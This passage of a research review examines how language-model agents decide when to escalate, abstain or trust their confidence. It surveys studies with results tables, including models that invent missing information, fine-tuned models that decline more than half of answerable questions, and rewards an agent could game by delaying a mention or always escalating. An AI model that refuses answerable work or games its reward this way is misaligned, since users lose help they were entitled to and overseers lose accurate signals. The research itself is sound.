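where $q$ is the senior's chance of being right, $\gamma$ the cost of the handover and $L$ the cost of a wrong answer. This is the earlier rule with an allowance for the senior's mistakes. Shaikh's simulation sets $q$ to 0.9, $\gamma$ to 0.15 and $L$ to 1, which gives a threshold of 75%.

Earlier in the task, it can be better to wait before handing over. The simulated junior starts with a 60% chance of success and takes 40 steps, each with a penalty of 0.002. Handing over immediately has a penalty of 0.15 plus 0.10 for the senior's expected errors, or 0.25 in total. Finishing without help has a penalty of 0.40 for expected errors plus 0.08 for the steps, or 0.48. But if the signals show by the end whether the junior has failed, it can finish every task and hand over only the 40% that went wrong, for an average penalty of 0.08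 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.18.

For this reason, the best threshold in the simulation was 2 to 8% during the work and 75% at the last step. A rule that left out the value of waiting handed over 62% of tasks at the first step.

All of this depends on accurate probability estimates. Shaikh proves that when the program uses the threshold at which finishing alone and handing over have the same expected loss, errors in the estimates add at most $L$ times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. To test the effect of overconfidence, he gave 30% of the simulated failures the signals of a success. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%, even though the system needed more help.

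Shaikh also tested the idea on two real Qwen coding models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using 257 short Python tasks. This test differed from the simulation in several ways.

| | Simulation | Real models |
|---|---|---|
| Junior's success rate | 60.1% | 62.3% |
| Senior's success rate | 90.1% | 80.9% |
| Senior's success on tasks the junior fails | about 90% | 55.7% |
| Rule for handing over | thresholds from optimal stopping | one fixed threshold |
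| Tasks handed over | 40% | 37% |
| Final success rate | 96.0% | 74.7% |

Shaikh acknowledges that the simulated system beat the senior model only because the simulation assumes the senior does equally well on easy and hard tasks. The real models tended to fail on the same tasks. Their signals were also much weaker. The belief's AUROC was 0.51 near the start of an answer, about the same as guessing, and only 0.76 at the end.

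Handing over early still had an advantage in the real test, reaching about 75% accuracy with 30% fewer generated tokens than letting the junior finish before deciding. However, this count treats tokens from the larger and smaller models as equally expensive. The test also didn't use the optimal-stopping thresholds or check whether better calibration increases the gains. Those thresholds may not matter much, because a well-chosen fixed threshold did almost as well in the simulation, with 95.8% accuracy at the same cost.

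Nobody labeled individual steps for this system. Its belief came from a simple statistical model trained on whether finished programs passed their tests. Shaikh advises against training a model to make the escalation decision directly, because the model would need retraining whenever prices changed. That objection applies less to DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuned model, which takes the cost ratio from its prompt.

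Some evidence suggests that labelling when to hand over helps. In *TACIT-Switch*, Lei and Huang (2026) had a teacher mark a range of steps at which a cheap model could plausibly hand over to a stronger one. When a separate program trained on these ranges chose when to hand over, the models solved 159 of 274 ALFWorld household tasks, compared with 137 when they switched at a fixed step, at similar cost. Handing over at nearby steps sometimes worked just as well, so the labels may not need to be precise.

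Timing also mattered in *LEASH* (2026), which studies agents that operate computers. On the tasks the system escalated most often, it succeeded 64.6% of the time and cost $0.67 per task. Shuffling the handover times lowered success to 60.4% and raised the cost to $0.79.

The best time to hand over may depend on what the stronger model receives. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), giving the stronger model the weaker model's full transcript was a poor trade-off between cost and quality, and passing on less of the transcript helped. A label that marks a good time to hand over with one amount of context may therefore be wrong with another.

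### When the right decision is not to answer

When nobody can supply the missing answer, the agent should abstain. The trade-off is similar to the one for escalation, except that the downside is an unanswered question instead of a handover. The evidence on abstaining bears more directly on outcome feedback, because researchers have compared models before and after training.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a user states a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't mention its weight. A good response asks for the weight or explains that the dose depends on it.

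Reasoning training made two models worse at abstaining. They abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions, and often invented the missing information. Their written reasoning expressed doubt, but they gave a definite answer anyway, so at least part of the problem was failing to act on their doubt.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outcome feedback, because reasoning training can also include imitating worked solutions. Kirichenko and colleagues come closer to isolating it with Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention fell during the last stage, which was reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check.

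This is a fair criticism of ordinary correctness rewards, but it doesn't show that models need step-level feedback. If every training question has an answer, abstaining never earns a reward. An obvious remedy is to add unanswerable questions and reward abstaining on them.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested that remedy alongside a process reward. They had found that models noticed the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept going. Their reward, called SURE, therefore penalizes reasoning that continues past that point:

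$$0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}.$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that a judge model identifies as mentioning missing information. If there is no such sentence, the penalty is zero. A model that first mentions missing information at sentence 10 and abstains at sentence 40 scores 0.625. If it abstains at sentence 12, it scores about 0.92. A model could also raise its score by delaying the mention, but the trained models mostly shortened their reasoning instead.

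The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The reward was SURE, plain accuracy, or accuracy with a length penalty, and all three improved abstention. The table shows results on AbstentionBench questions for the 4-billion-parameter models. The first figure in each cell is for questions that are subjective or rest on a false premise, and the second is for all others.

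| Reward | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46% / 69% | 64% / 72% |
| Accuracy only | 73% / 85% | 56% / 69% |
| Accuracy with a length penalty | 73% / 84% | 57% / 64% |
| SURE | 61% / 77% | 66% / 72% |

Models trained with the accuracy reward, which is pure outcome feedback, abstained more often than models trained with SURE, and the SURE models kept more of their ability to answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, however, all four SURE models gave fewer correct answers than their accuracy-trained counterparts, and only one of the four was clearly better at abstaining.

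The process reward had a more consistent effect on efficiency. On unanswerable questions, average reasoning length fell from 1,261 tokens to 591 with SURE, but only to 1,170 with the accuracy reward. So these models didn't need step-level feedback to learn to abstain, though it helped them stop sooner.

Training models to abstain can also make them abstain too often. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) presents a benchmark built from a wiki about the game Minecraft. Its 300 unanswerable questions are about features that the wiki documented only after the models' searchable copy was made, such as the protection offered by copper horse armor. Another 700 questions have answers in that copy.

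On the benchmark, allowing models up to two more rounds of searching lowered average correct abstention from 56.4% to 46.4% and barely changed accuracy on answerable questions. One model correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searching it found a page about the Magma Cube and treated the two as the same. An agent rewarded for searching longer would need to recognize when its results are only loosely related to the question.

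Thakur and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. The table compares them with the models they were built from and with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | at least 78.7% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
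| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | at least 78.7% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |

The two Trust-Align models declined more than half of the questions they could have answered. They were about as accurate as before on the ones they attempted. Training had raised their threshold in the escalation rule, making them more reluctant to answer, but had not made them much better at recognizing which questions they could answer.

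The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, which was trained to answer only from retrieved documents, whereas this benchmark also accepts answers from memory. Abstain-R1 did better, but much of the change came from its prompt. With the same prompt and no abstention training, Qwen2.5-3B declined 75.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of answerable ones. Abstain-R1's training therefore raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts at answerable questions by only 2.8 points.

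None of this tests feedback on individual steps, but a step-level reward could fail in the same way. If it scores an agent only on cases where it should decline or escalate, the agent can earn the maximum reward by always doing so. Training also has to include cases where the agent should go ahead, and penalize it for declining or escalating in those cases.

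## Does process feedback improve calibration?

An escalation rule needs an accurate estimate of the agent's chance of success, and training on correct answers doesn't reliably produce one. Process feedback might help by scoring the agent's confidence at several points in its work instead of only at the end. Results in mathematical reasoning are fairly encouraging, but few experiments separate the effect of scoring confidence along the way from the effect of scoring it at all.

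### What correctness training does to confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (March 2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. They measured the model's confidence using the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote. During training, average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model ended up almost equally confident in all its answers.

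The researchers measured overconfidence using positive calibration error, which counts only the groups of answers where average confidence exceeds accuracy. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | How the researchers measured confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Positive calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Word probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.80 |
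| After GRPO | Word probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.75 |
| Before training | Stated by the model | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.61 |
| After GRPO | Stated by the model | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.53 |

The paper emphasizes that positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, but it fell when measured with stated confidence, and ECE fell on both confidence measures. Accuracy had risen by 11 points, so high confidence was more often justified. The 0.362 is also larger than ECE, which shouldn't be possible, because by the paper's own formula positive calibration error includes only some of the terms in ECE. The evidence of harm to discrimination is more convincing, since discrimination got worse on both measures. After training, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

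Ma, Wen and colleagues also explain why adding a calibration reward can lower accuracy. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, training the model toward right answers also raises its average confidence. But when the model is already overconfident, a calibration reward lowers that average. They prove that the two updates conflict under these conditions.

The proposed remedy, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), separates the correctness and calibration objectives. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then its confidence. The correctness reward updates only the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward updates only the confidence. The confidence target is a weighted average of the answer's correctness and the success rate of its group of rollouts. If two of eight rollouts are right and the weights are equal, the target is 0.625 for a right answer and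 0.125 for a wrong one.

DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.128. Without the separation, accuracy was 57.3% and ECE was 0.258. RLCR, which adds a Brier penalty to the ordinary reward, had 56.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.139. As in Thinkless, much of the gain came from assigning credit to the right tokens.

One weakness of the design is that it penalizes the absolute gap between confidence and target, which is not a proper scoring rule. In the example, a model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would minimize its penalty by always reporting 0.125 confidence, although its true chance of being right is 0.25.

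DCPO uses no labels for intermediate steps. A process method therefore has to beat well-designed outcome feedback, and beating plain GRPO isn't enough.

### Agents forecasting their own success

Coding agents are overconfident too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large software changes. A second agent running on the same model forecast whether each attempt would succeed. It could read the code but not run it, and it made forecasts before the attempt, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished patch.

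In the table, each cell gives the average forecast, then the AUROC.

| When the agent made the forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% succeeded) | Gemini 3 Pro (22% succeeded) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27% succeeded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
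| After the work | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| After the work, with instructions to find bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |

The agents grew more doubtful as they worked, but this is weak evidence of good monitoring because their forecasts for successes and failures stayed within about 5 points of each other. Claude's forecasts fell by 46 points on attempts that succeeded and 38 points on attempts that failed, so a rule that escalated after a large drop would have interrupted successful attempts slightly more often than failed ones. Gemini's forecasts did become more informative as the work went on, but it had only 22 successes. The AUROC estimates are also rough throughout. For example, the 95% interval for GPT's first forecast runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

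Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but for GPT it lowered forecasts almost equally for good and bad patches. A simple statistical rescaling of the original forecasts did far better, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 against 0.30. This suggests that developers can easily correct general optimism once they have some labeled outcomes. Telling good attempts from bad ones is harder, and rescaling can't help if it keeps the forecasts in the same order.

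These models are about a year old, and the study trained none of them, so it can't show whether outcome training caused the overconfidence.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that calibration on individual steps doesn't guarantee calibration on whole tasks. Suppose an agent takes two steps, states 90% confidence in each, and is right on each 90% of the time. Its step estimates are perfectly calibrated, but the chance that both steps are right is 81% if the errors are independent, 90% if they always occur together, and 80% if they never do. The paper also found that, on real runs from four models, agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict better than a baseline that used only the step number.

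### How RLCM scores confidence partway through

The most direct test of process feedback on confidence is RLCM (reinforcement learning with confidence margin), from *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, April 2026). RLCM cuts a model's solution off at several lengths. At each cut $b$, it makes the model give an immediate answer four times. The label $Y_b$ is the share of these answers that are right.

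Unlike sampling continuations, this method doesn't let the model keep working, so a promising half-finished proof gets a label of 0 if the model can't yet give the answer. The label is therefore more useful for deciding when to stop than for deciding when to backtrack or escalate.

A small neural network, called a probe, takes the model's internal activations at the cut as input and outputs a confidence $C_b$ between 0 and 1. The model itself never outputs a confidence. The probe is trained to predict $Y_b$, and this training doesn't alter the model.

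The margin reward compares the better cuts with the worse ones in the same solution:

$$R_{\text{margin}} = \text{mean of } C_b \text{ where } Y_b \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \;-\; \text{mean of } C_b \text{ where } Y_b < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If either set is empty, its mean counts as 0. The full reward is 1 for a right final answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus 0.1 times the margin. Here are three invented solutions, each with four cuts.

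| Solution | Forced answers right at each cut | Probe's confidence at each cut | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the answer halfway | 0, 1/4, 3/4, 1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
| Could answer from the first cut | 3/4, 3/4, 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 |
| Never gets there | 0, 0, 1/4, 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0 − 0.30 = −0.30 |

When all the cuts fall on one side, there is nothing to compare, and the reward just favors higher or lower confidence. The margin is also not a proper scoring rule. If forced answers are right half the time at every cut, the calibrated confidence is 0.5, which gives a margin of 0.5, but a confidence of 1 would give a margin of 1.

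Training the probe with the log score keeps its confidence calibrated. The margin reward instead trains the model, making it more likely to write solutions whose good and bad stages the probe can tell apart. It also slightly favors solutions that could give the right answer early.

### What RLCM improved

Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The fairest comparison in their main results is between the three models whose confidence came from a probe: the original model and the versions trained with GRPO and RLCM. The table gives the ECE of these three and of RLCR, whose confidence is a number that the model writes out.

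| Benchmark | Original, probe | GRPO, probe | RLCM, probe | RLCR, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.132 | 0.203 | 0.133 | 0.065 |
| AMC | 0.067 | 0.045 | 0.070 | 0.111 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.059 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.205 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.061 | 0.243 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.123 | 0.321 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.130 | 0.091 | 0.189 |

RLCM had the lowest average calibration error. Its accuracy was 61.8%, almost the same as GRPO's 62.1% and above the original model's 54.3%. But RLCR was best calibrated on MATH-500 and GRPO on AMC. RLCM's calibration gains over the original model came from the two sets of AIME problems, and it was no better calibrated than that model on the three easier benchmarks.

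The increase in error after GRPO came entirely from underconfidence, not the overconfidence that critics of outcome training usually describe. On MATH-500, for instance, the model got 89% of the answers right, but the probe's confidence estimates were too low. The overconfident part of the error was 0.066 in the original model and 0.065 after GRPO. RLCM cut it to 0.036.

The comparison with RLCR is weak evidence about process feedback, because the feedback and the way of measuring confidence both changed, and we can't tell which made the difference. RLCR's ECE of 0.189 is almost twice that of the original model with a probe, which had no other calibration training. This is probably because a probe learns directly from correctness labels and can output any value, whereas models tend to state the same few numbers. Another baseline took its confidence from word probabilities, which clustered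 near the top of the scale, and had an ECE of 0.232.

Even in the probe comparison, some of RLCM's lead may come from a better probe. RLCM's probe learned alongside the model throughout reinforcement learning, while the other two were trained afterwards, for at most 100 steps, on about 10,000 examples from 80 problems.

Another experiment trained the same kind of probe during reinforcement learning and changed only the reward on its confidence. The table includes GRPO for reference, with the probe that the researchers added later.

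| Reward on confidence | ECE, OlympiadBench | ECE, AIME 2024 | ECE, AIME 2025 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, final confidence only | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.317 | 47.5% |
| Brier score, every cut | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.171 | 46.4% |
| Margin, every cut (RLCM) | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.123 | 47.1% |
| None (GRPO) | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.195 | 47.3% |

Applying the Brier score at every cut, instead of only to the final confidence, more than halved the average calibration error, from 0.247 to 0.112. This is the best available evidence that step-level feedback itself improves calibration. But the version that scored only the final confidence had nearly twice the error of GRPO, which had no calibration reward. A penalty for miscalibration shouldn't have that effect, so something else probably went wrong in that version, perhaps in its probe. Compared with GRPO, the Brier score at every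 cut reduced the average error by only about 0.02, and the margin reduced it by about 0.05.

The experiment also included a margin reward on the final confidence, which did worse than RLCM on all three benchmarks. This isn't a fair comparison, because that version rewarded confidence in right answers without penalizing confidence in wrong ones.

RLCM had lower expected calibration error (ECE) than GRPO on code, logic and science questions, which were outside its training data. The difference was clearest on code (0.051 against 0.130). In a second model, Qwen3-4B, RLCM cut ECE on AIME 2025 from 0.169 to 0.056, compared with 0.132 for GRPO.

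Wang, Zuo and colleagues also counted phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" in solutions to AIME 2025 problems. GRPO made these self-correction phrases much rarer, while RLCM kept them at about the original model's rate, although its reward had no term for them. This doesn't establish that RLCM improved backtracking, because phrase counts don't show whether the model changed course after writing the phrases or whether it was right to do so.

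### Teaching a wider range of confidence first

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that calibration rewards often fail because models rarely state low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled answers from three models and found that fewer than 5% came with a stated confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, so it has few chances to reinforce low confidence when the model is likely to be wrong.

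The paper proves that the push toward a given confidence value weakens as the model becomes less likely to state that value. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right and chooses between saying 0.9 and saying 0.3. Under the Brier score, saying 0.3 is better by 0.36 on average. If the model says 0.3 half the time, the push toward 0.3 is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.09. If it says 0.3 only 1% of the time, the push is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.36 ≈ 0.0036, about 25 times weaker.

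The proposed fix, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's correctness. It then balances the examples so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns to state these confidences for all the answers but learns the reasoning only from the correct ones, so it isn't trained to repeat mistakes.

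They tested CalibSFT with five methods that already reward calibration, including RLCR and DCPO. The last two rows are averages over the five.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.72 | 0.469 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.80 | 0.255 | 0.61 |
| Calibration-aware reinforcement learning | 0.183 | 0.78 | 0.319 | 0.67 |
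| CalibSFT, then the same reinforcement learning | 0.132 | 0.85 | 0.181 | 0.70 |

All five methods improved both calibration and discrimination, in mathematics and in other subjects, and accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.5 points on average. With CalibSFT alone, ECE on subjects outside the training data fell by almost half, but AUROC dropped from 0.657 to 0.612. The model was less overconfident overall but worse at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones, and reinforcement learning corrected this.

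CalibSFT's labels all come from final answers. Its result doesn't contradict RLCM's, because the study didn't test step-level rewards. But it suggests that some of RLCM's lead over RLCR may come from using a probe, which isn't limited to the few confidence values a model is used to stating, rather than from step-level rewards. If so, RLCR might catch up once its model learns to use the whole scale.

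### Confidence at the end, midway and in decisions

Step-level feedback looks helpful but not necessary for calibrating confidence in a final answer. Developers can get large improvements from final-answer labels by separating the objectives or training a wider range of confidence first. Another option is CREDO, the method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), which reads confidence directly from the model instead of having the model write a number, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce the calibration error. In mathematics and code, CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods tested. Nobody has yet compared RLCM with the best of these alternatives using the same confidence measure.

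The case for process feedback is stronger for confidence midway through the work, since a reward on the last estimate alone doesn't directly train the earlier ones. When researchers cut solutions off at different lengths, RLCM had the lowest ECE at nearly every length. The closest test on agents, though, is less encouraging. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the ALFWorld household tasks. At every step, the agent stated its chance of completing the task, and the reward scored each estimate against the final result.

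Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. In a control that rewarded only the correct format, it was 0.43. But much of the improvement came from the agent learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts run longer, and the agent's average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16.

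Discrimination improved less, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty, and found no reliable improvement over the untrained agent. The agent had learned to recognize hard tasks sooner, but not to recognize when an attempt was going badly. That could help it decide whether to hand a task over at the start, but not when to backtrack. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the same training did help the agent distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task during the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full episode.

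These labels were final results copied to every step, so they don't show when an attempt went wrong. A model might learn more from labels that differ from one point to the next, like RLCM's, but nobody seems to have tried them on an agent that acts in an environment.

More accurate confidence estimates can also improve decisions made by other software. Wang, Zuo and colleagues had models answer each question several times, then weighted each answer's vote by the model's confidence in it. Compared with a plain majority vote, this raised accuracy by 1.5 points for RLCM and 0.4 for GRPO, and lowered it by 0.8 for RLCR. They also tested a rule on AMC problems that stopped the reasoning when confidence was high enough or stayed too low. With this rule, RLCM used far fewer tokens than GRPO for similar accuracy.

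Little evidence suggests that better confidence estimates alone lead a model to make better decisions on its own. RLVB improved decisions without consistently making beliefs more accurate, and rewarding only the beliefs failed. A developer who wants an agent to act on its confidence probably has to train the action too or enforce it from outside the model.

### An experiment to isolate step-level feedback

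A good test would vary only which confidence estimates earn a reward and where their labels come from. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build a control for such a test. Its models stated their confidence once before reasoning and again after answering. The reward scored the first estimate against the success rate of all rollouts on that question, and the second against the correctness of that answer. In the control, the researchers swapped the two targets, so the models still received both kinds of label but at the wrong moments.

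On familiar mathematics problems, the swap raised the ECE of the final confidence from 0.022 to 0.087 in a 30-billion-parameter model but barely changed it in a 7-billion-parameter one. On three sets of unfamiliar questions, the matched targets gave lower ECE in both models. So matching each label to its point in the process can affect calibration, even when all the labels come from final answers.

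The same idea would work for an agent that repairs code. The versions of the agent would differ only in their calibration reward. Each would state its chance of success at the same checkpoints, earn the same reward for a working repair, and start from the same supervised training, which would include practice in expressing low confidence.

| Version | Estimates that earn a Brier reward | Label for each estimate |
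|---|---|---|
| No calibration reward | None | None |
| Final estimate only | The last one | Whether the repair worked |
| Every estimate, final result | All | Whether the repair worked |
| Every estimate, own label | All | Success rate of continuations from that checkpoint |
| Every estimate, shuffled labels | All | The same success rates, shuffled among the checkpoints of that attempt |

If scoring only the final estimate did as well as the other methods, any calibration reward would be enough. If scoring every estimate helped but shuffled labels worked as well as correctly placed ones, the benefit would come from more frequent scoring. Correctly placed labels would have to do clearly better than the alternatives to show that the agent had learned from information about particular steps.

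The versions without sampled continuations should get enough extra rollouts to match the computing budget of the versions with them. Each version also needs several training runs, since differences of 0.02 in ECE can easily be noise. After training, the researchers should fit a new probe to every model in the same way, which would avoid the uneven probe training in the RLCM comparison.

An agent could score well on expected calibration error (ECE) just by learning the average success rate. The main measure should therefore be Hathidara's comparison of successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step. The researchers could then apply one escalation rule to every version of the agent, with fixed penalties for errors and handovers, and add up each version's penalties. They should also let each agent decide when to hand over, because an agent with better estimates may still not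 act on them.

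## What experiments on human learners show

Psychologists and education researchers have run similar comparisons on people, giving one group feedback on how they work through a problem and another group feedback on their results. People tend to change whatever behavior the feedback targets. Whether they also get better at the task seems to depend on how the experimenters chose that behavior.

### Feedback on where people look

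In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies* (2022), Callaway, Jain and colleagues taught people to plan in an online game. The player moves a spider three steps from the center of a web to its edge and collects a reward at each stop. The rewards start out hidden, and revealing one costs $1 of game money. The first reward is at most $4 and the second at most $8, but the last is −$48, −$24, $24 or $48. The best strategy is therefore to reveal the final rewards first and head for a $48 one as soon as it appears.

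Every click is a decision to gather more evidence, and moving the spider is a decision to stop. The researchers calculated the long-run value $Q(b,c)$ of each choice $c$, given what the player had seen so far, $b$. The penalty for a choice depended on how far it fell short of the best one:

$$\text{loss}(b,c) = \max_{c'} Q(b,c') - Q(b,c).$$

Suppose the best destination a player has seen pays $24 and one is still hidden. Looking at it costs $1 and has a one-in-four chance of revealing $48, which is $24 better. Ignoring the smaller rewards along the way, the look is worth 24/4 − 1 = $5 on average, so a player who moves without looking loses about $5. Players who made this mistake had to wait 2 seconds plus a time proportional to the loss, and a message showed them where to look instead. Players also had to wait if they looked when they should have moved.

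Like the action score in the cups puzzle, this loss doesn't depend on what the hidden location contains. For a second group, the tutor knew all the rewards when judging the first move and told learners, for instance, that they should have gone left, so a sensible move could bring a penalty through bad luck. A third group got no feedback but still played for rewards, which arguably makes it a closer equivalent of outcome training than the second group.

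Each group practiced on ten problems and then took a test without feedback. In the table, 0 is the score for choosing a path at random and 100 is the score of the best known strategy.

| Test | Feedback on looking and stopping | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Harder game with five steps | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Harder game, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
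| Planning a cheap road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

Both control and task performance improved. In the first test, people who had received feedback on looking and stopping checked a final destination first on 97.7% of problems, compared with about 65% in the other groups. In a mediation analysis, this change accounted for the whole gain in score. The experiments didn't measure confidence, so they provide no evidence about calibration.

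The method also worked in a game where rewards were equally variable at every step and the best strategy was much less obvious. People scored 77.2 with feedback on looking and stopping, 63.0 with feedback on moves and 59.0 with none. But only 16.8% of the tutored group's play resembled the best strategy, so people can gain from this kind of feedback without fully learning what it is meant to teach.

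Transfer to the road trip was weak, and the lead over people who got feedback on their moves was small enough to be due to chance. In a follow-up experiment, people kept using the strategy they had learned even in a setting where it had no particular advantage. They had learned a good strategy for one kind of problem, but not how to recognize which problems it suits. *Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) describes a later tutor that applies the same approach to problems people can observe only in part, which is closer to what an agent faces when debugging unfamiliar code.

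Callaway and colleagues also tested the delay, which resembles a reward, separately from the message, which resembles a supervised label. Scores were 87.5 with both, 77.7 with the delay alone, 71.8 with the message alone and 75.8 with neither. Neither component had a significant effect alone. This is only weak evidence that a reward needs an explanation, because people had ten practice problems and a model in training can have thousands of scored attempts.

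### Better requests for help, but no better geometry

Students using tutoring software make a choice much like an agent's decision to escalate, since they can attempt a step or ask for a hint. Many use hints badly. In one set of records, 30% of students' actions were hint requests that came too quickly for them to read anything in between.

*Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues, 2011) describes a "Help Tutor" added to a commercial geometry program. The tutor compares each student action with a model of good help-seeking and shows a message when an action differs from the model, but leaves the decision to the student. The first study had 58 students. The second had 67 and added a classroom lesson on asking for help and exercises in which students assessed their own skills.

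Help-seeking errors looked like a good target. *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, a project report by Roll, Aleven and colleagues, classifies 17% of actions in the first study as help-seeking errors. Students who made more of them learned less geometry (a correlation of −0.42).

Feedback from the Help Tutor reduced students' errors in using hints. They spent longer reading hints and were less likely to click through to the last one. The change lasted after the tutor was switched off. In the month after the second study, students who had used it spent 12 seconds on a hint before asking for another, compared with 8 seconds in the control group. On paper tests, however, students who had used the tutor were no better than the control group at using optional hints, although those in the second study were better at describing what a student ought to do.

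The students' geometry didn't improve in either study. Roll and colleagues describe the test scores as a virtual tie, so it is hard to argue that there was a real effect too small to detect. The findings cover hint use and test scores, but not whether students' ratings of their own skills became more accurate.

The researchers suggest that poor motivation might cause both the bad help-seeking and the poor learning, in which case correcting the help-seeking would not address the cause. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* similarly suggests that students may already know how to use hints well but prefer a quick answer. Another explanation is that the Help Tutor checked how long students spent on a hint, not what they did with it, and a student can look at a hint for 12 seconds without learning anything.

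### Answering for the method or for the result

Experiments on accountability compare people who expect to justify their method with people who expect to answer for their results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews laboratory studies that mostly favor accountability for the method. In one, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that accountability for the method led to better-calibrated probability judgments. One proposed reason is that telling people to be accurate doesn't tell them how. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared telling people to be accurate to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player.

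Better calibration doesn't have to mean more accurate forecasts, however. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, had reviewed ways of splitting the Brier score into parts. A standard version groups forecasts by stated probability. If group $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of the forecasts, with stated probability $f_k$ and actual frequency $o_k$, and the overall frequency is $\bar{o}$, then

$$\text{Brier} = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}) + \sum_k w_k (f_k - o_k)^2 - \sum_k w_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2.$$

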